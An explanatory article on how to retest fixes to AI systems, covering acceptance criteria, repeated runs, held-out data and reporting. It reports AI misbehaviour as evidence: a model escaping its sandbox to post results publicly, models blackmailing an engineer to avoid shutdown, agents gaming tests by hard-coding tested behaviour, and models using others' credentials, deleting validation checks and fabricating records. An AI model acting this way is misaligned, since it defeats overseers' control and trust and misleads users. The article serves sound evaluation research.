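# Retesting a fix to an AI system: independent data, fixed acceptance criteria and the place of human review

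## What is a retest of a mitigation, and what is it meant to show?

A retest is a test that developers run on a system after changing it to remove a known failure, so that they can decide whether to accept the change. The practice comes from ordinary software. *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the German testing company imbus, defines retesting as running failed test cases again to judge the corrective action. In artificial intelligence, the corrective action is a mitigation, or fix, which is any change to an AI system intended to remove or reduce a known failure. It may be more training, a new instruction, a filter on the outputs, or a second program that monitors the first and can stop it.

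A retest is one step in a loop. Somebody finds a failure and proposes a cause. Developers make a fix aimed at that cause and test the system again. A person or a program then accepts the fix or sends it back.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full turn of this loop. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods took actions that nobody had approved. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from such failures. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that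 tracks the whole course of the model's work and can halt it. Then it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low in severity and restored limited access. Outsiders cannot check this decision because the account doesn't give the number of replayed environments, the catch rate or a pass mark set in advance.

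In 2026, developers' decisions to release a model depend on a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, which Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The cycle is often hurried. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four. Under the standard SecureBio reports against, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

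Much of the cycle also runs without people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small language model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator for a score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. The best method for each failure was selected from roughly 150 scored methods. No human team would retest 150 fixes by hand in two days, so the quality of the decision depends on the quality of the test. Similarly, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote of its own releases in November 2026 that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that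 it scored better on evaluations someone built.

### An office agent and its pass mark

In an invented example, a company has an AI agent that reads mail, books meetings and sends messages for its staff. Sometimes it sends a message that nobody authorised. The developers write 1,000 scenarios, run the agent once through each, and count 59 failures, a rate of 5.9%. Before anyone attempts a fix, the developers write down their acceptance criterion, which is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

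That sentence is the core of an acceptance criterion, the rule for judging test results as a pass or a fail. ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, defines acceptance criteria in its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* as what a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised party accepts it. For an AI system the rule has five parts, and the developers' sentence covers only some of them.

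- The measure is what they count. Here it is the share of scenarios in which the agent sends at least one unauthorised message.
- The scoring rule says how to label a single run. Someone has to settle whether a draft that the agent saved but never sent is a failure, and whether a reply copied to one person too many is.
- The sample is the set of scenarios in the retest: where they come from, how many there are, and how often the agent runs through each.
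- The threshold is the 1%, together with the 95% confidence.
- The number of attempts is how often the developers may bring a fix to the test. A pass on the first try and a pass on the ninth are different evidence.

The 95% confidence level limits how often the developers accept a fix that does not meet the criterion, an error called a false acceptance. From the retest, they calculate an upper limit for the true failure rate, using a method whose limit falls below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The fix passes only if that upper limit is under 1%, so an observed failure rate of 0.9% is not enough unless the sample is very large. A fix whose true failure rate is 1% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing any single retest. The confidence level does not limit false rejections, in which the developers turn down a fix that does meet the criterion. How often those happen depends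 on the sample size and on how far the true rate is below 1%.

If the office agent's fix is falsely accepted, staff and their correspondents will keep receiving messages that nobody approved. A false rejection sends the developers back to work on a fix that was already good enough, and they may start to blame the test.

With a thousand runs per retest, an LLM judge usually reads the transcripts. This is a language model that grades another model's outputs, so its mistakes directly affect the score. One way to measure how often it makes mistakes is to plant seeded failures, which are known bad cases, among the transcripts and see how many it catches. An automated acceptance chain links the scenarios, test environment, runs, judge, score and threshold so that a fix passes or fails without a person deciding. Chen and colleagues' set-up comes close to one, since their evaluator can disqualify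 a method on its own.

### Three questions for one retest

"Does the fix work?" covers three separate questions, and a good answer to one of them can sit beside a bad answer to another.

The narrowest question a retest can answer is whether the reported failures are gone. Software testers call this confirmation testing, which imbus defines as testing after a repair to confirm that the failure does not come back. For the office agent, it means running the 59 failed scenarios again. This step is necessary because a fix that leaves those failures in place has not worked. But passing all 59 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them would pass on a second run without any fix.

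The company mostly wants to know whether unauthorised messages have become rarer in general, since it will never meet those 59 scenarios again in exactly that form. An instruction never to write to the finance mailing list without asking might fix a dozen of the failures but leave the agent just as likely to post in the wrong chat channel. To check for this, the developers need independent data, meaning test cases that played no part in designing, training or choosing the fix. A fresh run is any new execution of the system, on an old or a new scenario, whose result nobody has yet seen, so rerunning the 59 scenarios gives fresh runs but not independent data.

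Data used to choose between fixes is no longer independent either. If the developers compare six candidate fixes on 300 new scenarios, those scenarios become a validation set, and the winner's score on them overstates how well it works, because it was chosen for that score. For the final decision they need a held-out test set, which they don't use until they have chosen a fix. The same data can be a test set for one question and a validation set for another. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents for each kind of failure and used it to check whether the improvements carried over. They also used scores on that hidden benchmark to pick among the leading methods for two further checks, on larger models and in simulated conversations. They state that the benchmark was a validation set for that choice, and they treat the simulated conversations, which they didn't use to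 select anything, as the test.

Anthropic's paper of 13 November, as Business Standard reports it, separates observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular intervention changed the behaviour. The office agent's criterion is observational. The failure rate could fall below 1% even if the fix did nothing, because the model's supplier shipped an update in the same week or the new scenarios happened to be easier. To show that the fix lowered the rate, the developers have to run the old agent and the new one side by side under the same conditions. A company that only wants a safe agent may be content with the low rate, provided the scenarios resemble real use, but one that plans to put the same fix into five other products should want the comparison.

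A retest should also check whether the fix made anything else worse. If the office agent never sent a message, it would have a failure rate of zero and pass the criterion, so the retest needs at least one more measure, such as the share of authorised messages the agent sends. In software, this kind of check is called regression testing, and imbus' *regression testing* gives the ISTQB definition: testing to detect whether a change has introduced or uncovered defects in unchanged parts of the software.

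Chen and colleagues built a check of this kind into their loop. They disqualified any method, however good its safety score, if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This check catches large losses but can miss small ones.

A model can improve on one measure and fall short on another, as happened with a release that OpenAI called off in September 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on what the company calls laziness, which means giving up or cutting corners when a task gets difficult. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, according to a statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was also less honest than GPT-6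 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). A test that measured only persistence would have passed the model. The case is only a parallel, because GPT-6.1 Astra was a whole new model and not a fix for one failure. But Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope that is close to the one the office agent's developers face. An agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles is more useful, but it is also more likely to send something it shouldn't.

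### Why one run per case is not enough

With most conventional programs, a failing test case keeps failing until someone changes the code. A language model can fail a test and later pass it without any change, because it generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer.

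In practice it usually doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the company sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. This happened because the servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and a different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Rounding then gives slightly different sums, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. With specially written routines the company got 1,000 identical answers, though the model ran more slowly. That makes a test repeatable, but it would not show how the office agent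 behaves when a colleague words the same request a little differently.

Differences of phrasing in a biography are harmless. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested whether the safety decision itself changes. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, running each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. At temperature 0 the figure was still 5% to 12%. Some of these changes come from inconsistent labelling by the judge model. For one of the four models, Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 to the judge alone. The unstable prompts also cluster in grey areas, above all requests for copyrighted text, so these percentages probably do not carry over to larger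 models or to other failures. But an unauthorised message is often a grey area too, which is a reason to expect some inconsistency from the office agent.

Agents add another source of variation, because an early difference in a run changes everything they do afterwards. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times through the same 500 programming tasks in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst scores in a configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, even though nothing had changed between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. A failure rate near 1% would vary by fewer percentage points, but the office agent's pass mark allows only one percentage point of variation.

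*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) states, "One run is a sample, not a measurement of a point." It also recommends discarding runs that failed because the test equipment broke down, such as when a sandbox died, so that the score describes the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves, then compares the same tasks across two settings to see which improved and which got worse. Developers can make the same comparison before and after a fix to find regressions that an unchanged average would hide.

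OpenAI warns in a footnote to its account of the replay that a replayed run may not repeat the same misaligned action, because of randomness and because the reconstruction of the environment was imperfect. If the action does not recur, the safeguard may have worked, or the model may not have attempted the action in that run.

Suppose the office agent sends an unauthorised message in one out of five runs of some scenario. It will pass a single run 80% of the time, and five runs in a row about 33% of the time. The 59 failures are then probably a mixture of scenarios that the agent nearly always fails and scenarios that it failed by chance, and the 941 passes likely include some scenarios that it would fail if they were run again.

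## Why is passing on the original failures weak evidence?

Suppose the office agent's developers test a proposed fix by rerunning the 59 scenarios the agent failed, and it now fails only 31 of them. That drop of nearly half is weak evidence that the fix works, because the agent would do about as well without it.

### Failures that disappear by themselves

Suppose the agent always sends an unauthorised message in 30 of the 1,000 scenarios, and does so 3% of the time in the other 970. One run through the whole set would then produce about 59 failures, 30 from the first group and about 29 from the second.

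Now the developers change nothing and rerun only the 59 failed scenarios. The 30 constant failures fail again. Each of the 29 chance failures has a 3% chance of failing again, so about one of them does. The total is 31, which is 48% fewer than before, although the agent's true failure rate is still 5.9%. The total fell because the developers didn't rerun the other 941 scenarios, about 28 of which would fail this time.

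Cases selected for a bad result do better on average the next time, because some of them were selected through bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect grows with the share of failures that are due to chance. If all 1,000 scenarios had the same 5.9% failure rate, a rerun of the 59 that failed would give three or four failures on average, and a worthless fix would seem to remove 94% of the problem. If developers may also rerun the scenarios until everything passes, a worthless fix is even more likely to pass by chance.

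The remedy is a control run, in which the developers run the unfixed agent again beside the fixed one. If both fail about 31 of the 59, the fix has done nothing. But a control run on the original failures can still exaggerate a fix that does something. Suppose a fix works on 20 of the 30 constant failures, which now fail only 3% of the time, and changes nothing else. The number of failures to expect then depends heavily on the test:

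| Comparison | Unfixed agent | Fixed agent | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 59 failures: first run against rerun | 59.1 | 11.5 | 81% |
| The 59 failures: both agents rerun | 30.9 | 11.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 fresh scenarios of the same mix: both agents | 59.1 | 39.7 | 33% |

The middle row is correct for those 59 scenarios, but it makes a fix for constant failures look more useful than it is, because half of the 59 are constant failures, compared with 3% of the full set. Only the last row estimates what the company's staff would notice. It also shows that the fixed agent is still at 4%, far above the 1% the acceptance criterion allows. Both agents should run on the same fresh scenarios in the same period.

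Software engineers use a version of the control run to check their tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which coding agents extend one software feature through several stages. The benchmark includes a test of new behaviour only if it failed on the reference code before the change and passed afterwards. A test that also passes on the old code can't show that the change achieved anything.

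### Fixes that fit only the reported cases

The developers read the 59 transcripts and notice that many of the unauthorised messages begin "Following up on behalf of". They add a filter that blocks any message containing those words. In repeated runs, the unfixed agent fails the scenarios and the fixed agent passes them, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference. On new scenarios the agent opens its messages in other ways, and the filter misses them. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people who work from 59 transcripts tend to fix what is in them.

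A patch can pass every test used to create it and still fail others. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using 998 buggy versions of small programs from an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment and one produced mostly by a tool from a correct solution. Two automatic repair tools searched for changes that made a program pass all the instructor's tests, while the second set was withheld. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the withheld tests, and the students' own patches had the same weakness. The programs were tiny and the tools worked largely by random search, so the 75% is a poor guide to how today's coding agents perform, but later studies use the same design.

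*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) tested patches that language models wrote for 449 real bug reports from Python projects. One system wrote a patch from each report, and a second system wrote a test from the same report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed hidden tests taken from the real repair. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed their generated test failed the hidden tests.

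Ahmed and colleagues took the 220 Claude patches that at first failed the generated test and let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. After revision, 22 patches passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. One of the bugs made a web page display stored data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked a single value, and the revised patch passed it. But when a value could not be converted to the standard format, the patch displayed a blank, where the hidden test expected the value itself. The 22 probably involved harder bugs or worse tests to begin with, so revision alone may not explain why so many were wrong. Still, passing a test after repeated revision is weak evidence that a fix works if the developers were using that same test to guide their revisions.

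Withheld tests can also miss incorrect fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three tools on a standard coding benchmark and found that 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct even though they failed tests written by the projects' developers. Among the patches that passed the benchmark's checks, 29.6% behaved differently from the human repair. A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, but manual inspection found that 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly incorrect.

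An AI system can also fit its work to a test that is accurate. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library, and scored the results on 222 tests of behaviour. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents scored between 148 and 189. In twelve other runs, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. Eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, parts of the requested library were missing or unused. The agents had written the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page on which the tests ran.

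To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled pieces of library code and ran the tests again. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a run with a working library, switching off that code made 12 of the 29 fail. The study covers only one component and two agents, and doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Developers can check a fix the same way, by switching it off and running the tests again. If the score doesn't change, something other than the fix produced it.

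### Training close to the test

When the fix is more training, training on near-copies of the test is the equivalent of blocking a phrase. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic after finding that the company's models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such evaluations.

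Kutasov and colleagues first generated dilemmas similar to those the model had failed, and trained it on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with a training set nearly three times as large. But these gains were mostly confined to the kind of situation the model had trained on, and the researchers report that training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on broader, held-out automated audits.

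A very different training set did better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain and no action to take. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's score on the original evaluation as much as training on near-copies did, though the largest set of near-copies had 85 million tokens. The model also scored better on an older version of the wider audit. The improved score is informative because the training conversations are so different from the test that the model could not have improved by learning what to do in the test's kind of scene.

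The same difference appears in finished models, but the score on the original evaluation doesn't show it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on that evaluation, where Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero through training on near-copies, and Opus 4.5 reached zero without them. In situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

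Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak, but it is hard to know whether a problem is narrow. Fixing a badly worded template may be enough if it causes all of the office agent's failures, but it won't be if they come from a general readiness to act without permission.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested whether protection learned in one kind of task carries over to another. Shen trained two versions of a small model (4 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it achieves. The tasks had stated rules, but breaking them could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. One version received only the task reward, while the other had a penalty subtracted from its reward whenever it broke a rule. Both trained only on software repair, where a model could cheat by altering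 checks or reusing outdated evidence. Shen then tested them on resource allocation, where a model could cheat by spending more than its allowance. The table gives the number of attempts in which each version broke a rule.

| Task | Starting model | Trained on task reward alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (used in training) | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Resource allocation (not used in training) | 29 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
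| New allocation cases (not used in training) | 39 of 62 | 46 of 62 | 39 of 62 |

The penalty prevented everything that reward alone had taught the model to do on software repair. On allocation, the result depends on which models are compared. Shen compares the two trained versions and finds that some protection carries over, as violations drop from 36 to 27 and the 95% interval for the difference just excludes zero. Compared with the starting model, the version trained with the penalty shows almost no gain on the first set of allocation cases and none on the second. Developers need the comparison with the starting model to know whether the system is safer than before they began, and a perfect score on software repair does not provide it.

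Protection carried over much better in another of Shen's experiments. Models trained on resource tasks faced new tasks whose rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The version trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the version trained on reward alone. Protection can extend to a different kind of task, but the size of the effect varies so much that developers have to measure it.

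### Failures that move, and agents that stop acting

A fix can also remove the reported failure and cause another one. Suppose a new instruction forbids the office agent to send email without permission. The agent obeys but puts the same text into a calendar invitation that goes to the same people. If the retest counts only emails, the measured failure rate falls even though the recipients still get the text.

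Researchers have measured this kind of damage in software repair. Smith and colleagues found that when student programs already passed most of their tests, both repair tools were more likely to make the programs worse on the withheld tests than to improve them. A program that is mostly correct has more working behaviour to break than faults to fix. Even when Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the hidden tests, 5.8% of the Claude patches that passed those tests and 11.3% of the GPT-4o ones broke something that had worked before.

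More recent agents seem to break working behaviour less often. Wang and colleagues tested ten of them in 2026, including agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found that earlier behaviour had broken in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked. The tasks differ from Ahmed's, so the figures don't form a trend, but they count against the idea that every fix causes damage elsewhere. The agents' main weakness was overlooking their own mistakes. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, they never noticed the error. An agent's own report that its fix works is therefore poor evidence, and weaker still if the agent then builds on that fix.

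A safety fix can also make a system refuse too much. Counting the authorised messages that the office agent still sends reveals only the worst cases. Shen used a more sensitive test that gives the model the same task twice, changing only the allowance from tight to generous. In one comparison, the model trained with the penalty finished the tightly limited task without a violation in 91.7% of attempts, against 72.9% for the starting model. With the generous allowance, it used the extra allowance without a violation in 93.8% of attempts, against 68.8%. The improvement in both conditions shows that the model had learned to respond to what was permitted rather than simply becoming more restrictive.

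The office agent's developers could copy this by writing each fresh scenario in two versions that differ in one line, where the user either has or hasn't approved the message. An agent that always sends or never sends will fail one version, so only an agent that takes account of the approval can pass both.

### Reporting the rate before and after

Outsiders need the control run's result as much as the developers do. If a company reports only that its agent fails 0.8% of the time after a fix, readers can't tell whether the fix greatly reduced failures or the agent already rarely failed on those scenarios.

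Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI make a similar case for the most serious risks. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, they argue that companies should test what a model can do with no safeguards and again with all of them in place, because either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every request for help with a chemical weapon may still be able to provide it. Safety then depends entirely on the refusals, and someone who gets round them with a jailbreak, or steals the model and retrains it, can use the unprotected version. A model that complies with such requests but can't give useful help may be harmless for now, but its safeguards will not be good enough for a more capable successor.

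In early 2025, companies seldom published results both with and without safeguards. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI published both for its o1 model, but Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic published only results from a version of Claude that rarely refused. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI models asked for a comparison of the two.

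*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a small demonstration with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. The two models scored about the same, 70–75%, on questions about hazardous chemistry, but when the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so the knowledge test is only a stand-in for testing those versions, and they describe their risk thresholds as arbitrary.

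Before-and-after comparisons face practical obstacles. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so no "before" version exists unless they build one. Publishing exactly what an unprotected model can do may also help people who want to misuse it, so Bowen and colleagues would let companies give the details to government bodies and tell the public less.

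Neither obstacle matters much for an ordinary fix. The office agent's developers still have the old agent, and disclosing its failure rate isn't dangerous. Unlike FAR.AI's "before" version, theirs lacks only the fix under test and keeps every other safeguard. They should report both agents' failure rates on the same fresh scenarios.

### What the original failures can still show

The 59 scenarios are still useful because they can show that a fix doesn't work. If the fixed agent still fails the 30 constant ones, the fix has failed, and the developers can learn this in an afternoon without using up fresh scenarios. They should compare the number of failures with the 31 expected from an unfixed agent, not with the original 59.

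Rerunning the old failures can also show that a fix has stopped working. A new model version, a longer prompt or an extra tool may undo it months later, when nobody is thinking about unauthorised messages. In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues reran tests of existing behaviour at every stage to catch such breakages, and found that the agents' own tests rarely covered earlier stages. The old failures should therefore be rerun automatically whenever the system changes.

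Scenarios that failed by chance make poor regression tests. If 29 scenarios each fail 3% of the time, there is a 59% probability that at least one will fail in any rerun, even if nothing has changed. Before storing the 59 original failures, the developers should run each scenario several times on both agents and keep as regression tests those that the old agent fails nearly every time and the fixed agent nearly always passes.

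## What makes retest data independent, and how long does it stay so?

The office agent's developers need scenarios that played no part in the fix. They could write a thousand more themselves by the end of the week, or pay another firm to write them over a month. Passing the outside firm's set would be stronger evidence that the fix works. Either set loses some of its independence, and so some of its value as evidence, each time a score on it influences the next version of the fix.

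### Degrees of independence

Test material can be new in several ways, and each rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Retest material | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of old scenarios | The first good run was not luck | The fix may fit only these scenarios |
| New scenarios from the same source | The fix works on the kind of case this source produces | The source may leave out whole kinds of case |
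| Scenarios from another source | The fix doesn't depend on one author's habits | The format may still be the one the developers tuned on |
| Another kind of test, such as a long conversation in place of single prompts | The behaviour holds up as a situation develops | The developers' idea of the failure may be too narrow |
| A test built by other people | The result doesn't rest on the developers' idea of the failure | The outsiders may be measuring a different failure |

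The developers can combine these. For example, an outside firm could write long conversations based on the mail of a sales department where none of the developers has worked. Outsiders help because people who write both the fix and the scenarios bring the same assumptions to each. If the developers never considered that a calendar invitation can carry a message, neither their fix nor their new scenarios will cover invitations. For safeguards against deliberate misuse, the retest also needs testers who study the safeguard and adapt to it, since a fixed set of old attacks can't represent an opponent who changes tactics.

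Adversarial audits can find failures that a fixed set of tasks cannot record. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes them as one of three approaches, alongside fixed sets of tasks and monitoring during training and use. The auditors are AI agents given a large amount of computing power to find faults. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

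Retest data can also be too different from the data used for tuning. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents searched for fixes to ten kinds of failure, required each held-out benchmark to probe the same mechanism as the tuning benchmarks, but with different material. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both deception, but a fix for one might not help with the other. If a fix for lying under pressure were retested on instructed lying, it could be rejected even though it did what its developers intended.

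Their ten held-out benchmarks also vary in how much they differ from the tuning data. The power-seeking benchmark consists of unseen games from the same collection of text adventures, so its result is evidence about new cases of a familiar kind. The hallucination benchmark is a different dataset. The benchmark for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the model processes, tests the model in a setting where it uses tools, so its result is evidence about a new kind of task. Where the researchers could find no separate benchmark, they split one in two.

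### How choosing between fixes uses up the data

Suppose the agent fails 6% of the time and the developers try 20 fixes, none of which has any effect. They run each version once on the same 200 scenarios. A version fails 12 on average, but the counts vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will fail only about 6. The developers see the failure rate drop from 6% to 3% and pick that version. On 200 new scenarios it will fail about 12 again.

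The size of this illusion depends on the number of tries and on how many of the failures are due to chance. With 150 useless fixes, the best would show a failure rate of about 2%. If half of the failures are constant, as in the office agent's original scenarios, every version fails those and only the rest can vary, so the best of twenty useless fixes would show about 4%.

When some of the fixes work, the highest-scoring one is usually somewhat better than the others and also somewhat luckier. Only a run on the held-out test set can separate the real improvement from the luck.

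A test set loses its independence when developers use it to choose between candidate fixes. If they read the transcripts of held-out failures and adjust the fix in response, those scenarios are no longer independent either. A pass or fail result alone reveals much less, but developers who see many such results can still end up tailoring the fix to the test set.

### What a hidden test gives away through its scores

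Keeping the scenarios secret is not enough to keep retest data independent if the developers see a score after every attempt. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this in *The Ladder* (2015) for machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a leaderboard.

Suppose someone submits 100 lists of random answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes/no questions. Each list gets about half of them right, some slightly more and some slightly fewer. The person then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, which puts those lists above half, and answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 lists. The vote scores about 60% on the hidden test, although it contains no knowledge, and 50% on new questions.

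The gain comes from combining many lists that each beat chance slightly by luck. A random list's score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so after the reversals the average list is right on 51.3% of this particular test. On any one question, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5 votes. The chance that the majority is correct is Φ(1.26/5), or 60%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *k* lists and *n* questions, the expected score is roughly Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)), so it depends on the ratio of lists to questions. On this test, ten lists would give about 53% and 400 lists about 69%.

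A team that keeps each change that lowered the failure rate, drops each change that raised it, and combines the ones it kept is doing something similar to submitting random answers, but more slowly. If most of the changes have no real effect, much of the combined improvement will appear only on that test set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developers can study a working set as much as they like, but only a program can access the held-out set. The program scores each candidate fix on both sets. If the scores agree within a tolerance, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the working-set score, so the developers learn only that the two scores are close. If the scores disagree, it returns the held-out score with noise added and counts the disagreement towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developers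 have to retire the held-out set.

The method uses ideas from differential privacy, which was developed for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. No single test case can noticeably change the answers developers receive, so they can't tailor the fix to particular cases. They can query a test set protected this way far more times than an ordinary one.

In exchange, the held-out set has to be larger, the scores are less exact, and everyone must go through the program. The loss of precision is a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose the tolerance is half a percentage point, and a fix fails on 0.8% of the working set and 1.2% of the held-out set. The program would usually report 0.8%, which is below the office agent's 1% mark even though the held-out rate is above it. The method is therefore better suited to development than to the final decision.

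Blum and Hardt's own, simpler remedy is a program that reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of five percentage points, almost none of the random lists would produce a new score, so the entrant would not know which ones to reverse. But this protects only the best score on a leaderboard, and a developer whose fix is slightly better would not find that out. A small team will often find it easier to use each test set for one decision and then write a new one, with a limit on the number of attempts.

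### An automated search that kept a test in reserve

Chen and colleagues faced selection on a much larger scale. For each of ten failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel, reading each other's results on a shared forum and leaderboard. The agents tried to fix small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures were deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, hallucination, prompt injection, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

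The first protection was variety in the tuning data. The agents optimised their methods on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator worked out how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. When the researchers let agents tune on a single benchmark, the fix did not generalise, which is the same problem as with the office developers' filter on one opening phrase.

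The agents knew the names of the tuning benchmarks and their scores but never saw the test cases. Nobody told them that a held-out benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked their access to that benchmark's data.

The researchers first took the top method on the leaderboard for each failure and ran it on the held-out benchmark, where it beat the untrained model on all ten. The held-out scores had played no part in choosing those methods, so the result is independent. It is also evidence that heavy tuning can produce a fix that works beyond the tuning data, at least when the benchmarks are varied. The researchers later used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, and from then on the benchmark was a validation set.

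The final test used simulated conversations from Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model, the auditor, invents a new scenario and talks with the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The same training also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

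Petri shares no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, but it isn't fully independent. The auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agents and the monitor that checked their code were Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude models share a weakness, such as failing to recognize some form of deception, every stage could miss the same problem. A test built by other people, or at least graded by another company's model, would reduce this risk.

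The leaderboard scores need more caution than the held-out results. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. But the agent's figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

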